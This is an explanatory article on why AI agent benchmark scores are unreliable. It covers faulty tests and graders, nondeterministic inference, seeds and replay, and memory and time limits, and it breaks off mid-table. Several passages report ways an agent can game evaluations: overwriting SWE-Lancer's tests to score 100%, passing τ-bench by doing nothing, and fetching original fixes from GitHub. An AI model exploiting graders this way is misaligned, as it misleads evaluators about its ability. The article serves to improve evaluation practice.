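The usual error bars do not reflect lasting faults. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI scores 87.4% ± 1.8. A margin calculated from repeated attempts would have looked just as narrow on version 2.0, where a test that rejected valid solutions could lower an agent's score by several points. Repeating faulty tasks also wastes money. Buchanan and colleagues calculate that, on the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens used in failed attempts went on work that proved solvable in version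 2.1.

The size of a correction depends partly on how auditors make it. The AI company Z.ai had already repaired 11 of the tasks. Where the instructions and tests disagreed, it rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the tests expect gives away part of the answer.

### Tests that reject correct code

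OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 benchmark tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The most common problem, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The human developers added this function in their fix, but its name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. A task from SymPy, an algebra package, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

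The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, more than four times the 3.6 points that separated its ten best entries in September 2026.

These faults affect some models more than others, because some have memorized the original solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the remark that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. A faulty test can thus reward a model for having seen the answer in training, which the simple model above does not account for.

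OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tests that covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass, and task descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. The maintainers have since released a second version of the benchmark with 642 tasks.

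The proportion of broken tasks does not show how far the scores were off, because some faults lowered scores and others raised them. The audit does not give a corrected total. If 200 tasks were broken, 72.6% were sound, and if 249 were broken, 65.9% were. The best score, 80.3%, is higher than either figure, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about 8% of the benchmark by the first count, or 14% by the second. It could have done so through weak tests, good guesses or memory.

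Other audits have found similar problems. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* reports 12 developer-confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the tasks its audit flagged raised average scores on all five benchmarks tested. The rise alone does not prove that those tasks were faulty, since removing hard tasks would also raise the average.

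### Graders that accept wrong work

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main requirements are task validity, which means that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and outcome validity, which means that the grader should pass a run if and only if the agent completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

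Only a few of the more than 40 checks concern random variation, such as whether end-to-end tests are flaky and whether judge models give the same verdict when they grade the same answer again. Most of the others concern lasting faults, and Zhu and colleagues found some very large ones.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Impossible requests count as passed if the agent changes nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
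| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Measured correctness is about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | A delay command in the database log counts as a successful attack, even if it never ran | Scores are up to 32.5 points too high |

The first two figures show what a useless or dishonest agent could score, and the published scores of ordinary agents may have been much more accurate. The figures for KernelBench and CVE-Bench come from work that agents produced, so they are better evidence of errors in real results. The τ-bench fault could still distort comparisons, because an agent that gives up easily gets credit for every impossible request. On the airline tasks, the agent that did nothing outscored one built on GPT-4o, which resolved 35%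 of them.

### A grader that overwrote the agent's work

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied another fault in τ-bench, which users had already reported. It arises from the way the grader works out what the shop's database should look like:

1. When the agent finishes, the database contains the agent's changes. The grader computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents.
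2. The grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution in it.
3. It computes a second hash and compares the two. The run passes if they match and the agent's replies contain any required information.
4. It returns the verdict but does not restore the agent's version of the database.

The fault does not affect this first verdict, because the grader takes the agent's hash before the reset. τ-bench's own software uses that verdict and does not read the database again. But Chen's harness called the grader a second time after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the two hashes matched and any agent passed the database check, even one that changed nothing and said goodbye.

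Chen had 4,320 runs with verdicts from this second reading. They covered four agents and 30 retail tasks, with several simulated customers, two languages and three repetitions. To correct the verdicts, Chen replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the original records exactly, which suggests that the replay was accurate. The measured success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 runs changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass.

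The simple formula gives a standard error of less than 0.4 points for a score of 94.3% on 4,320 runs, but the score was 28.8 points too high.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

The correction changed the leading agent, which counts against the claim that lasting faults leave rankings unchanged. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third. Its original 0.3-point lead over Qwen3.7-Plus could easily have been chance, as could Qwen3.7-Plus's current 1.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash now trails these two models by 8.8 and 7.6 points, and the 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero. The faulty verdicts had hidden this gap because they passed nearly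 everything.

This was a fault in how Chen's harness used the grader, so it does not mean that published τ-bench scores are 29 points too high. But public leaderboards have had related problems. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined two of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the leaderboard for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one case, a general-purpose agent trailed a scaffold built for airline tasks by 13 points on tasks involving the database. The overall gap closed when Liu graded the half that the grader had left ungraded. In another case, a correct and publicly announced repair to the grader reordered the leaderboard.

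### Testing a grader with deliberate faults

To test whether routine checks could catch such faults, Chen also inserted faults into the grader on purpose. Software engineers use this method, called mutation testing, to find out which bugs their tests would miss. Five of Chen's eight checks look for unwanted side effects. For example, grading must not change the database, the order in which the harness grades runs must not matter, and a crash in the grader must not leave altered data behind. The other three use runs whose correct grade is known. An agent that achieves nothing must fail, while the reference solution and a correct answer in an acceptable alternative spelling must both pass.

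Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of the grader and tried each on the retail tasks, the airline tasks and an artificial set of tasks. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the faulty grader demonstrably behaved differently from the sound one. The checks detected 54 of the 57 and raised no alarm on the repaired grader. The three misses all involved a grader that hides its own crashes, so the check for crashes detected no error and returned "not applicable".

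A simpler check, which graded the same run twice and compared only the verdicts, detected none of the 57 faults. Regrading every run to look for flaky tasks would therefore have missed them all.

The eight checks also missed a fault that was already in τ-bench. When an answer must contain a number, the grader accepts that number inside a longer one, so 540 can pass where the correct answer is 54. The corrected score of 65.5% may therefore be slightly too high. Chen wrote all the inserted faults, so the result of 54 out of 57 does not estimate how many unknown faults the checks would find. The checks also could not be used on a second benchmark, AppWorld, because an outside program cannot reconstruct the correct final state from AppWorld's records.

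Auditors who read tasks can miss faults that repeated grading would reveal. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents examine 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. The agents flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed defects in 12. The reviewers also found defects that the agents missed, including a grader for quantum-circuit tasks whose verdicts varied at random.

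## The views on whether variation should be removed or measured

A grader whose verdicts vary at random, like the one for the quantum-circuit tasks, needs repair. Researchers disagree about how to handle variation in web pages, simulated customers and the model's own output. Some want to remove as much of it as possible, so that a failed run points to a fault in the agent. Others expect agents to meet similar variation in real use and want to measure how consistently they cope with it.

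### The argument for deterministic environments

Ding and Wang (2026) make a broad case for removing variation in *Grounded Scaling*. They work at the e-commerce company Alibaba and are mainly concerned with the shops, search engines and business services that agents use after deployment. Companies designed these services for people. Search engines shuffle their top results for variety, and the same query can return different answers in different sessions. A person can tolerate this, but an agent may need many steps in a row to go right.

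Their example is an agent that buys supplies. It finds suppliers, compares prices, asks about customisation, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. Suppose the environment responds correctly at each step with probability δ, the steps are independent and the agent gets no second attempts. The chance that all *k* steps go right is then

$$P_{\text{success}}=\delta^k$$

With six steps, the chance of success is 53% if δ is 0.9 and 26% if δ is 0.8. Ding and Wang conclude that improving the environment brings exponential returns, while making the model more robust brings linear returns at best.

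The comparison with the model doesn't follow from the formula. If the agent gets each step right with probability *a*, the chance of success is (*a*δ)^*k*, so raising *a* by 5% helps as much as raising δ by 5%. The formula doesn't show which is easier to improve in practice.

The result also assumes that steps fail independently. If every step failed in 10% of sessions and none failed in the rest, each step would still work 90% of the time on average, but a job of any length would succeed 90% of the time. Ding and Wang acknowledge that clustered failures can raise the chance of success in this way, and that retries help. A second attempt at each step would raise δ from 0.9 to 0.99, and the chance of completing six steps from 53% to 94%. But they argue that time, cost and rate limits leave agents little room for retries.

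A more basic problem is that δ measures correctness rather than repeatability. Ding and Wang point out that an environment has a δ of zero if it returns the same wrong answer every time, and may have a high δ if its answers vary but are all correct. Their argument therefore supports removing variation only where it causes errors.

One argument for removing variation from benchmarks is that it makes failures easier to diagnose. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, observe that when a run fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause was a real defect, an unlucky sample, the environment or a mixture of these. Developers who can reproduce the run exactly can change one thing at a time until the failure disappears.

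### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Bjarnason and colleagues found at least as much spread between runs at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures, even though a temperature of 0 should make a model's output reproducible. The output still varies because of how servers add up numbers.

A model computes many long sums to choose each token. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

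Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common explanation that results vary because the parallel cores of graphics processors (GPUs) may finish in a different order each time. A model generating text normally uses no operation whose result depends on that order, and the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

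The real cause is that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when there are many requests, but some cores would be idle when there are few, so a kernel may split one long sum among several cores and then add the partial results. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, which the user cannot see or control.

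Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Agents have a further source of variation. Servers often keep the results of earlier calculations to avoid reprocessing the beginning of a long conversation. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that reusing these results also changes how the sums are grouped. A server groups them differently if it reads 100 tokens and then generates the next 50 than if it reads all 150 at once. An agent's prompt grows with every step, so how much of it the server has to reprocess can change from one run to the next.

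### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. The simplest way is to use one fixed configuration for every batch, even when another would be faster. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, its matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower.

Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, needs more care because it can involve very long sums. A standard kernel splits each sum into enough pieces to keep the cores busy, so it might cut 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the length of the pieces. With a length of 256, it always cuts the 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

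With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds without the kernels and 55 seconds with them. An improved attention kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built a deterministic mode on this work. vLLM, another such program, now has one too. Both modes can be slow on busy servers, and several groups have looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them using a fixed order of addition and discards any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size so that the ordinary kernels always run on the same shape.

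Xin and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels are not enough, because the serving program also selects kernels according to the batch. The deterministic modes solve this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the few values that determine the selection, six for one large model and nine for another. The figures below come from different models and workloads, but they show how far the overhead has fallen.

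| Source | Method | Cost of repeatable output |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Batch-invariant kernels | 62% more time for 1,000 short texts |
| *LLM-42*, January 2026 | Batch-invariant kernels | 56% lower throughput for a batch of 11 requests, even if only one needs repeatable output |
| *CoRun*, August 2026 | Batch-invariant kernels | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token |
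| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token |

Detent adds only 4% to 17% to the time per token, so for evaluators who run their own models, speed is no longer a strong objection to using it. They still have to keep the model, hardware arrangement and settings the same for its outputs to match. Evaluators who test a model through a company's public interface can't choose the model's kernels.

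### How much repeatable output helps a score

Xin and colleagues also measured how much server load changes a benchmark score. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, at temperature 0 and three levels of load. On a standard server, the model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the changes mostly cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. The effect on agents might be larger, since they take many more steps.

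On the same problems, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.6%, and Detent scored 93.5% with one group of settings and 94.2% with another. The scores of these three repeatable configurations covered a wider range than the ordinary server's did under changing load. Neither of Detent's scores differed significantly from SGLang's, so the range is probably due to chance. But anyone who used only one of these configurations would get the same score every time and might mistake it for a precise measurement.

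Making an agent's output repeatable hides the luck in its score but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent passes a task in 60% of ordinary runs. If every source of variation is fixed, it will pass every time or fail every time, and a trivial change such as an extra space in the prompt could reverse the result. Devstral-2's score in nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across ordinary runs. A fixed run would be a single draw from roughly that distribution, so the difference between two such agents' scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

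### Seeds, snapshots and replay

Evaluators can use seeds to make runs repeatable and still measure how much results vary. A seed is the starting number for a program's random draws, and the same seed always produces the same draws. An evaluator can run every task with ten different seeds at the model's normal temperature, report the average and the spread, and later reproduce any of the ten runs. This requires a server that always returns the same output for the same request and seed. In Xin and colleagues' tests, Detent reproduced all 512 sampled answers bit for bit, even though the other requests in the batch had changed.

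On an ordinary server, a seed doesn't guarantee the same output, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 50.01% and another 49.99%, and the server draws 0.5003. The draw is above 0.5001, so the server picks the second token. If a different batch size changes the rounding and raises the first token's probability to 50.05%, the same draw picks the first token. Even SGLang's deterministic mode failed to reproduce seeded answers in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different method of choosing tokens.

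A seed for the agent's model also doesn't affect the clock, the network or a simulated customer that runs on another server. Evaluators need other techniques to control those, and none of those techniques is complete.

| Technique | What it fixes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Random draws in one program | Rounding, timing and other programs |
| Pinned image | The operating system and packages in the container | Anything the agent or the tests download later |
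| Fixed clock | The date and time that programs read | How long programs take to run |
| Snapshot | Files and databases at the start of a run | Live websites and outside services |
| Record and replay | Responses from tools and websites | A request that is not in the recording |

The evaluator pins an image by referring to it by a hash of its contents, since a name such as "latest" can later point to a different image. A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment. The harness restores it before each run, which also stops one run from affecting the next.

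Record and replay works well for regrading a finished run. The harness repeats the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment, as Chen did to correct the τ-bench verdicts. τ²-bench grades all its runs this way. Chen describes two problems that τ²-bench users have reported. Some tools return the current time, so the replayed messages differ from the recorded ones. Tools also differ in whether they change the database before or after reporting an error. A strict replay can then fail, and a lenient one can credit the agent with changes it never made. A fixed clock would deal with the first problem but not the second.

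Replay is much less useful for testing a new version of an agent. If the old version searched for Tuesday flights and the new one searches for Wednesday flights, the recording has no matching response. The harness must generate a fake response, contact the live service or end the run. Ending the run penalizes the agent for doing something new.

### Offline grading

Coding benchmarks often download packages while the tests are running, so a failure or change at an outside service can change a result. Network access can also let agents find the original fix. Ding and colleagues, who regraded the Darwin Gödel Machine's patches, cite a report of agents that used package services to retrieve code from GitHub. Both problems are reasons to disconnect the grader from the network.

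To test whether this causes correct work to fail, Ding and colleagues took patches that had passed SWE-Bench Pro and regraded them with the benchmark's offline option. They could evaluate 281 patches. The offline option did not change the test set-up for 222 of these, which were written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The other 59 were for Go projects, whose tests may need to download packages, and all 59 passed offline.

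A result of zero rejections doesn't mean that the true rejection rate is zero. If *n* independent patches all pass, the 95% upper limit on the rejection rate is

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 59 patches, the upper limit is 4.95%. Ruling out a rate of 3% would take 99 patches. The 59 patches came from only 25 tasks, and the evidence is weaker if patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together. Applying the formula to the 25 tasks instead gives an upper limit of 11.3%. The sample also left out a Go task whose reference solution failed offline grading because the grader could not download a package.

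One remedy is to store the necessary packages in advance, and some training systems do this by caching everything the reference solution needs. The reference solution then passes, but another correct solution may need a package version that isn't in the cache.

Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a cache for 11 Go tasks whose reference solutions change a package version. The reference solution passed on all 11. They also tested 15 AI agent patches that the benchmark had accepted on seven of these tasks, and the cache made six of the patches fail in all three runs. On one task, agents built on three different models had each added a version of a library that the reference solution did not use. All six patches passed every time once the grader had the packages they required.

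The researchers chose these 11 tasks because they expected trouble, so 6 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often a cache rejects correct work. The result does show that removing noise can create a lasting fault. A grader with network access might fail occasionally when a download breaks, but the grader using the cache rejected the same correct solutions every time. The usual check, that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails, would not have revealed the problem.

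Supplying each patch with the packages it declares fixed all six cases. Ding and colleagues have not yet shown that this method still rejects incorrect patches. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro have kept their grader connected to the internet because some Go tasks download packages during the tests.

### The argument for measuring consistency

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, takes the opposite view from Ding and Wang. Bhardwaj regards variation as a normal property of agents that the testing method has to accommodate, whereas software engineers usually treat a flaky test as a defect to eliminate. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent sends customers' messages to the right department 93% of the time on Monday but 71% on Wednesday, after the supplier has updated the model without notice. A frozen test environment would not have prevented this drop, but regular measurements of the success rate could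 have detected it.

Huo and colleagues similarly argue that correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued". Several answers to the same request may be acceptable, and tools return noisy or incomplete information. An environment without timeouts gives no evidence about how an agent recovers from one. But Huo and colleagues want control as well as measurement, with testing tools that can both check how often an agent succeeds over many runs and replay a single run reliably enough to find a bug.

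Bhardwaj's method gives each test one of three verdicts. The developer chooses a required success rate, runs the agent several times and calculates a Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true success rate. For an observed rate *p* over *n* runs, it is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Unlike the simple standard error, this still gives a sensible range when an agent passes every run. The agent passes the test if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". The table applies this rule to an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs when the developer requires 85%.

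| Successful runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The third verdict is valuable because it stops a team from treating a lack of evidence as a pass. But a team with 50 such tests would need about 10,000 runs to be confident enough to approve even an agent that comfortably meets the requirement.

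### Stopping a test early

Bhardwaj reduces the number of runs needed by using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough to support a conclusion.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of failing an agent that is still at 90%, and a 10% chance of passing one that has fallen to 80%. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each result changes the total by the logarithm of how much likelier that result would be at 80% than at 90%:

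$$\text{success: }\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}=-0.118\qquad\text{failure: }\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=+0.693$$

The two accepted error rates determine when to stop:

$$\text{pass at }\ln\frac{0.10}{0.95}=-2.25\qquad\text{fail at }\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05}=+2.89$$

The agent passes if the total falls below −2.25, which takes 20 successes in a row, and fails if it rises above 2.89, which takes five failures in a row. One failure cancels about six successes, so an agent that fails two runs needs 31 successes to pass, for a total of 33 runs.

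By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj's example gives 52 and 34, which don't match the formulas printed beside it.) A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 102 for the same error rates, so stopping early saves nearly half the runs. The test takes longer if the true rate is between 80% and 90%, averaging about 80 runs at 85%.

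Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78%, from 100 runs to 22. But the agents in that experiment succeeded in every run, so the result shows how quickly the test passes a flawless agent and gives no evidence about how well it detects a decline. Bhardwaj also compared other features of the runs, such as their length and the tools the agents used, and detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. Such a change may be a useful warning, but an agent that uses different tools isn't necessarily worse.

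The method assumes that runs are independent, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that cached responses, rate limits and model updates can violate this assumption. Infrastructure errors are especially risky because the test can stop after five runs, so a network failure lasting a few minutes could be enough for a "fail" verdict. If crashes instead ruin 5% of runs at random, an agent that succeeds in 90% of intact runs has a measured success rate of 85.5%. The test would then fail the agent roughly 40% of the time, rather than the 5% that the developer had accepted.

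### Separating the agent's reliability from the environment's

Pass^k also counts such crashes against the agent, and more heavily than pass@1 does, because all *k* runs must succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 98% of runs when the environment works properly. If the environment never fails, the agent's pass^8 is 85%. If the environment ruins 2% of runs, pass^8 drops to 72%, while pass@1 falls only from 98% to 96%. Evaluators who want to measure consistency therefore have more reason to remove faults from the test environment than those who report a simple average.

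Some faults should count toward an agent's score. A customer whose agent will use an unreliable booking site needs to know whether the agent tries again after a timeout. Crashes in the evaluator's own container don't measure this, and how many an agent meets depends partly on the day it is tested.

Evaluators can both remove and measure variation by building a stable environment and then adding faults on purpose. Huo and colleagues mention ReliabilityBench, which tests agents under deliberate infrastructure faults. Ding and Wang have proposed but not run a similar experiment on τ-bench. A program would replace 0% to 30% of tool responses with plausible wrong ones, such as a price off by 5% or an outdated stock count. A fixed seed for each task and attempt would let other researchers reproduce the pattern of faults.

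For a task with six steps, Ding and Wang predict that success will fall from 100% to 12% as the share of wrong responses rises to 30%. That prediction assumes an agent that never makes its own mistakes and never recovers from a wrong response. A real agent might notice an odd price and check it again, and the gap between its score and the prediction would then measure its robustness. Ding and Wang designed the experiment to support the case for deterministic environments, but it would be at least as useful for measuring how agents cope with unreliable ones.

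Very high reliability is hard to measure even in a stable environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The formula for zero rejections gives almost the same number, since an agent must pass 299 independent tasks in a row to bring the upper limit on its failure rate below 1%.

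The proportion of tasks with wrong verdicts must also be well below 1%. If 2% of tasks were broken, even a perfect model could score only 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% time horizon at zero.

Random grader noise need not prevent evaluators from distinguishing an agent that is 99% reliable from one that is 95% reliable, since such noise was rare when Ding and colleagues regraded the Darwin Gödel Machine's patches. Defects that persist across runs are a much bigger obstacle. Evaluators can't tell these two agents apart on a benchmark with nearly as many defects as Terminal-Bench 2.0, however many times they run it.

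## How much servers, memory and time limits change scores

The computer that runs a benchmark can also cause wrong verdicts. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. The engineers traced the mismatch to how the cluster enforced memory and processor limits, then measured how much such limits change scores.

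### Anthropic's six resource settings

Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task specifies how much memory and processor capacity its container should have. Anthropic's cluster used the memory figure as both the guaranteed allocation and the limit above which a container was killed, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's hosting service allowed brief overuse, so two evaluators could follow the same specification and still test agents under different conditions.

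The engineers then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts (1x) to no cap.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (*p* = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Anthropic's explanation for the lack of a clear gain up to 3x is that most runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. That may be right, but a *p*-value of 0.40 doesn't rule out a real gain. The error rate fell by 3.7 points between 1x and 3x. If half of the runs that no longer crashed had passed, the score would have risen by about 1.9 points, which is close to the measured difference.

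Above 3x, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer hit an error had passed, those runs would account for less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from runs that could finish at 3x but failed the task. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start demanding processes and run heavy test suites.

In the statistical task described earlier, bn-fit-modify, a limit can decide which strategy scores higher. Suppose agent A always installs the standard data-science packages and then solves the task, while agent B always programs the mathematics from scratch and makes a mistake in one run out of five. B scores 80% under either a tight or a generous limit, but A scores 0% under the tight limit and 100% under the generous one. B is therefore the better choice for someone with a small server, and A for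 someone with a large one.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times at each memory setting, up to five times the baseline. Scores rose with each increase, but only by 1.54 points in total. If results varied between runs as much as Devstral-2's did in nano-agent, this gain would have a standard error of about 0.7 points and would be only just distinguishable from chance.

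### Why more runs don't remove the effect

Random memory spikes add noise to scores, but a limit that lowers the average score biases them. If an agent starts a heavy installation in 30% of its runs and the container crashes each time, the agent can pass at most 70% of its runs. Repeating the test a thousand times under the same limit gives a precise estimate of that lower rate but doesn't remove the bias.

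Suppose two laboratories test the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one with resources capped at 1x and the other with no cap. By Anthropic's figures, their expected scores differ by about six points. The difference between two single runs of an 89-task benchmark has a standard deviation of about five points, so the laboratories might attribute the gap to chance. If each averages 25 runs, the standard deviation falls to about one point, and the gap could be mistaken for strong evidence that one laboratory's model is better.

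The lower score an agent gets in a small container is a valid measure of what it can do there, but it underestimates what the agent can do with more memory. A score therefore means little without its resource settings.

Spreading runs over several set-ups can help when some set-ups raise scores and others lower them. The earlier variance formula for tasks and runs applies here, with set-ups in place of tasks. If average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between set-ups and 3.5 points between runs within a set-up, ten runs on one set-up give a standard error of 2.3 points, while two runs on each of five set-ups give 1.4 points. Anthropic's suggestion to repeat benchmarks at different times and on different days works the same way, since traffic on the model's servers rises and falls. Neither method helps with a memory limit that is too tight on every machine and every day.

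According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard's rules forbid submitters from changing the time, processor, memory or storage limits. Developers who publish their own scores often use other settings. Buchanan and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with up to three times the specified resources. The tests in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, used 16 GB of memory per container and a six-hour limit. Differences between such scores reflect the set-ups as well as the models.

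Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. That threshold is reasonable for moderate differences in memory, but different time limits can change scores by much more.

### Flaky tests that depend on processor time and memory

The results of ordinary software tests also depend on resources. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023), Silva, Gruber and colleagues ran the tests of 52 open-source Java, JavaScript and Python projects 300 times in each of 27 configurations. The baseline had four processor cores and 16 GiB of memory. Some configurations cut processor time to a tenth of a core, cut memory to half a GiB, or slowed the disk or network, separately and in combination. Others matched machines rented by Amazon to its customers.

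A flaky test counted as resource-affected if its failure rate under a restriction differed significantly from its baseline rate and it passed at least once under that restriction. The second condition excluded tests that could not run under the restriction. Of 608 flaky tests, 283 (46.5%) met this definition. Only 86 flaky tests had appeared at the baseline, although some of the increase to 608 came from the much larger number of runs.

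One of their examples is a test from a Java project that runs JavaScript code in an isolated environment.

| Processor cores | Memory | Failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GiB | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 GiB | 18 |
| 0.1 | 16 GiB | 80 |

Restricting only processor time exposed 109 resource-affected tests across all projects, compared with 64 for memory, 12 for disk and one for network. Memory mattered most in the Python projects, but 52 of the 64 memory cases came from one project, setuptools.

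Silva and colleagues chose projects with known flaky tests, so their 46.5% figure is not an estimate for software in general or for benchmark graders. Their Python results help explain why a shortage of processor time changed so few verdicts when Ding and colleagues regraded the Darwin Gödel Machine's patches. Those patches were all for Python projects, and Silva and colleagues found that restricting processor time alone exposed only two of the 99 resource-affected Python tests. Ding and colleagues gave every container 8 GiB of memory, so they did not vary memory, to which Python tests seemed more sensitive.

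Silva and colleagues found that adding resources beyond a certain point did not significantly reduce failures any further. Most problems occurred with less than one core or less than 1 GiB of memory. Extra memory can only prevent failures in a software test, because the test does the same work on a larger machine, but an agent can use that memory to do different work. This is why Anthropic's success rates kept rising after most of the crashes had disappeared.

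### Time limits

Time limits can change scores more than Anthropic's memory settings did. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 proprietary models five times each on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with and without the benchmark's time and memory limits. All 13 scored higher without the limits, by 5.6 points on average.

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
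|---|---|---|---|
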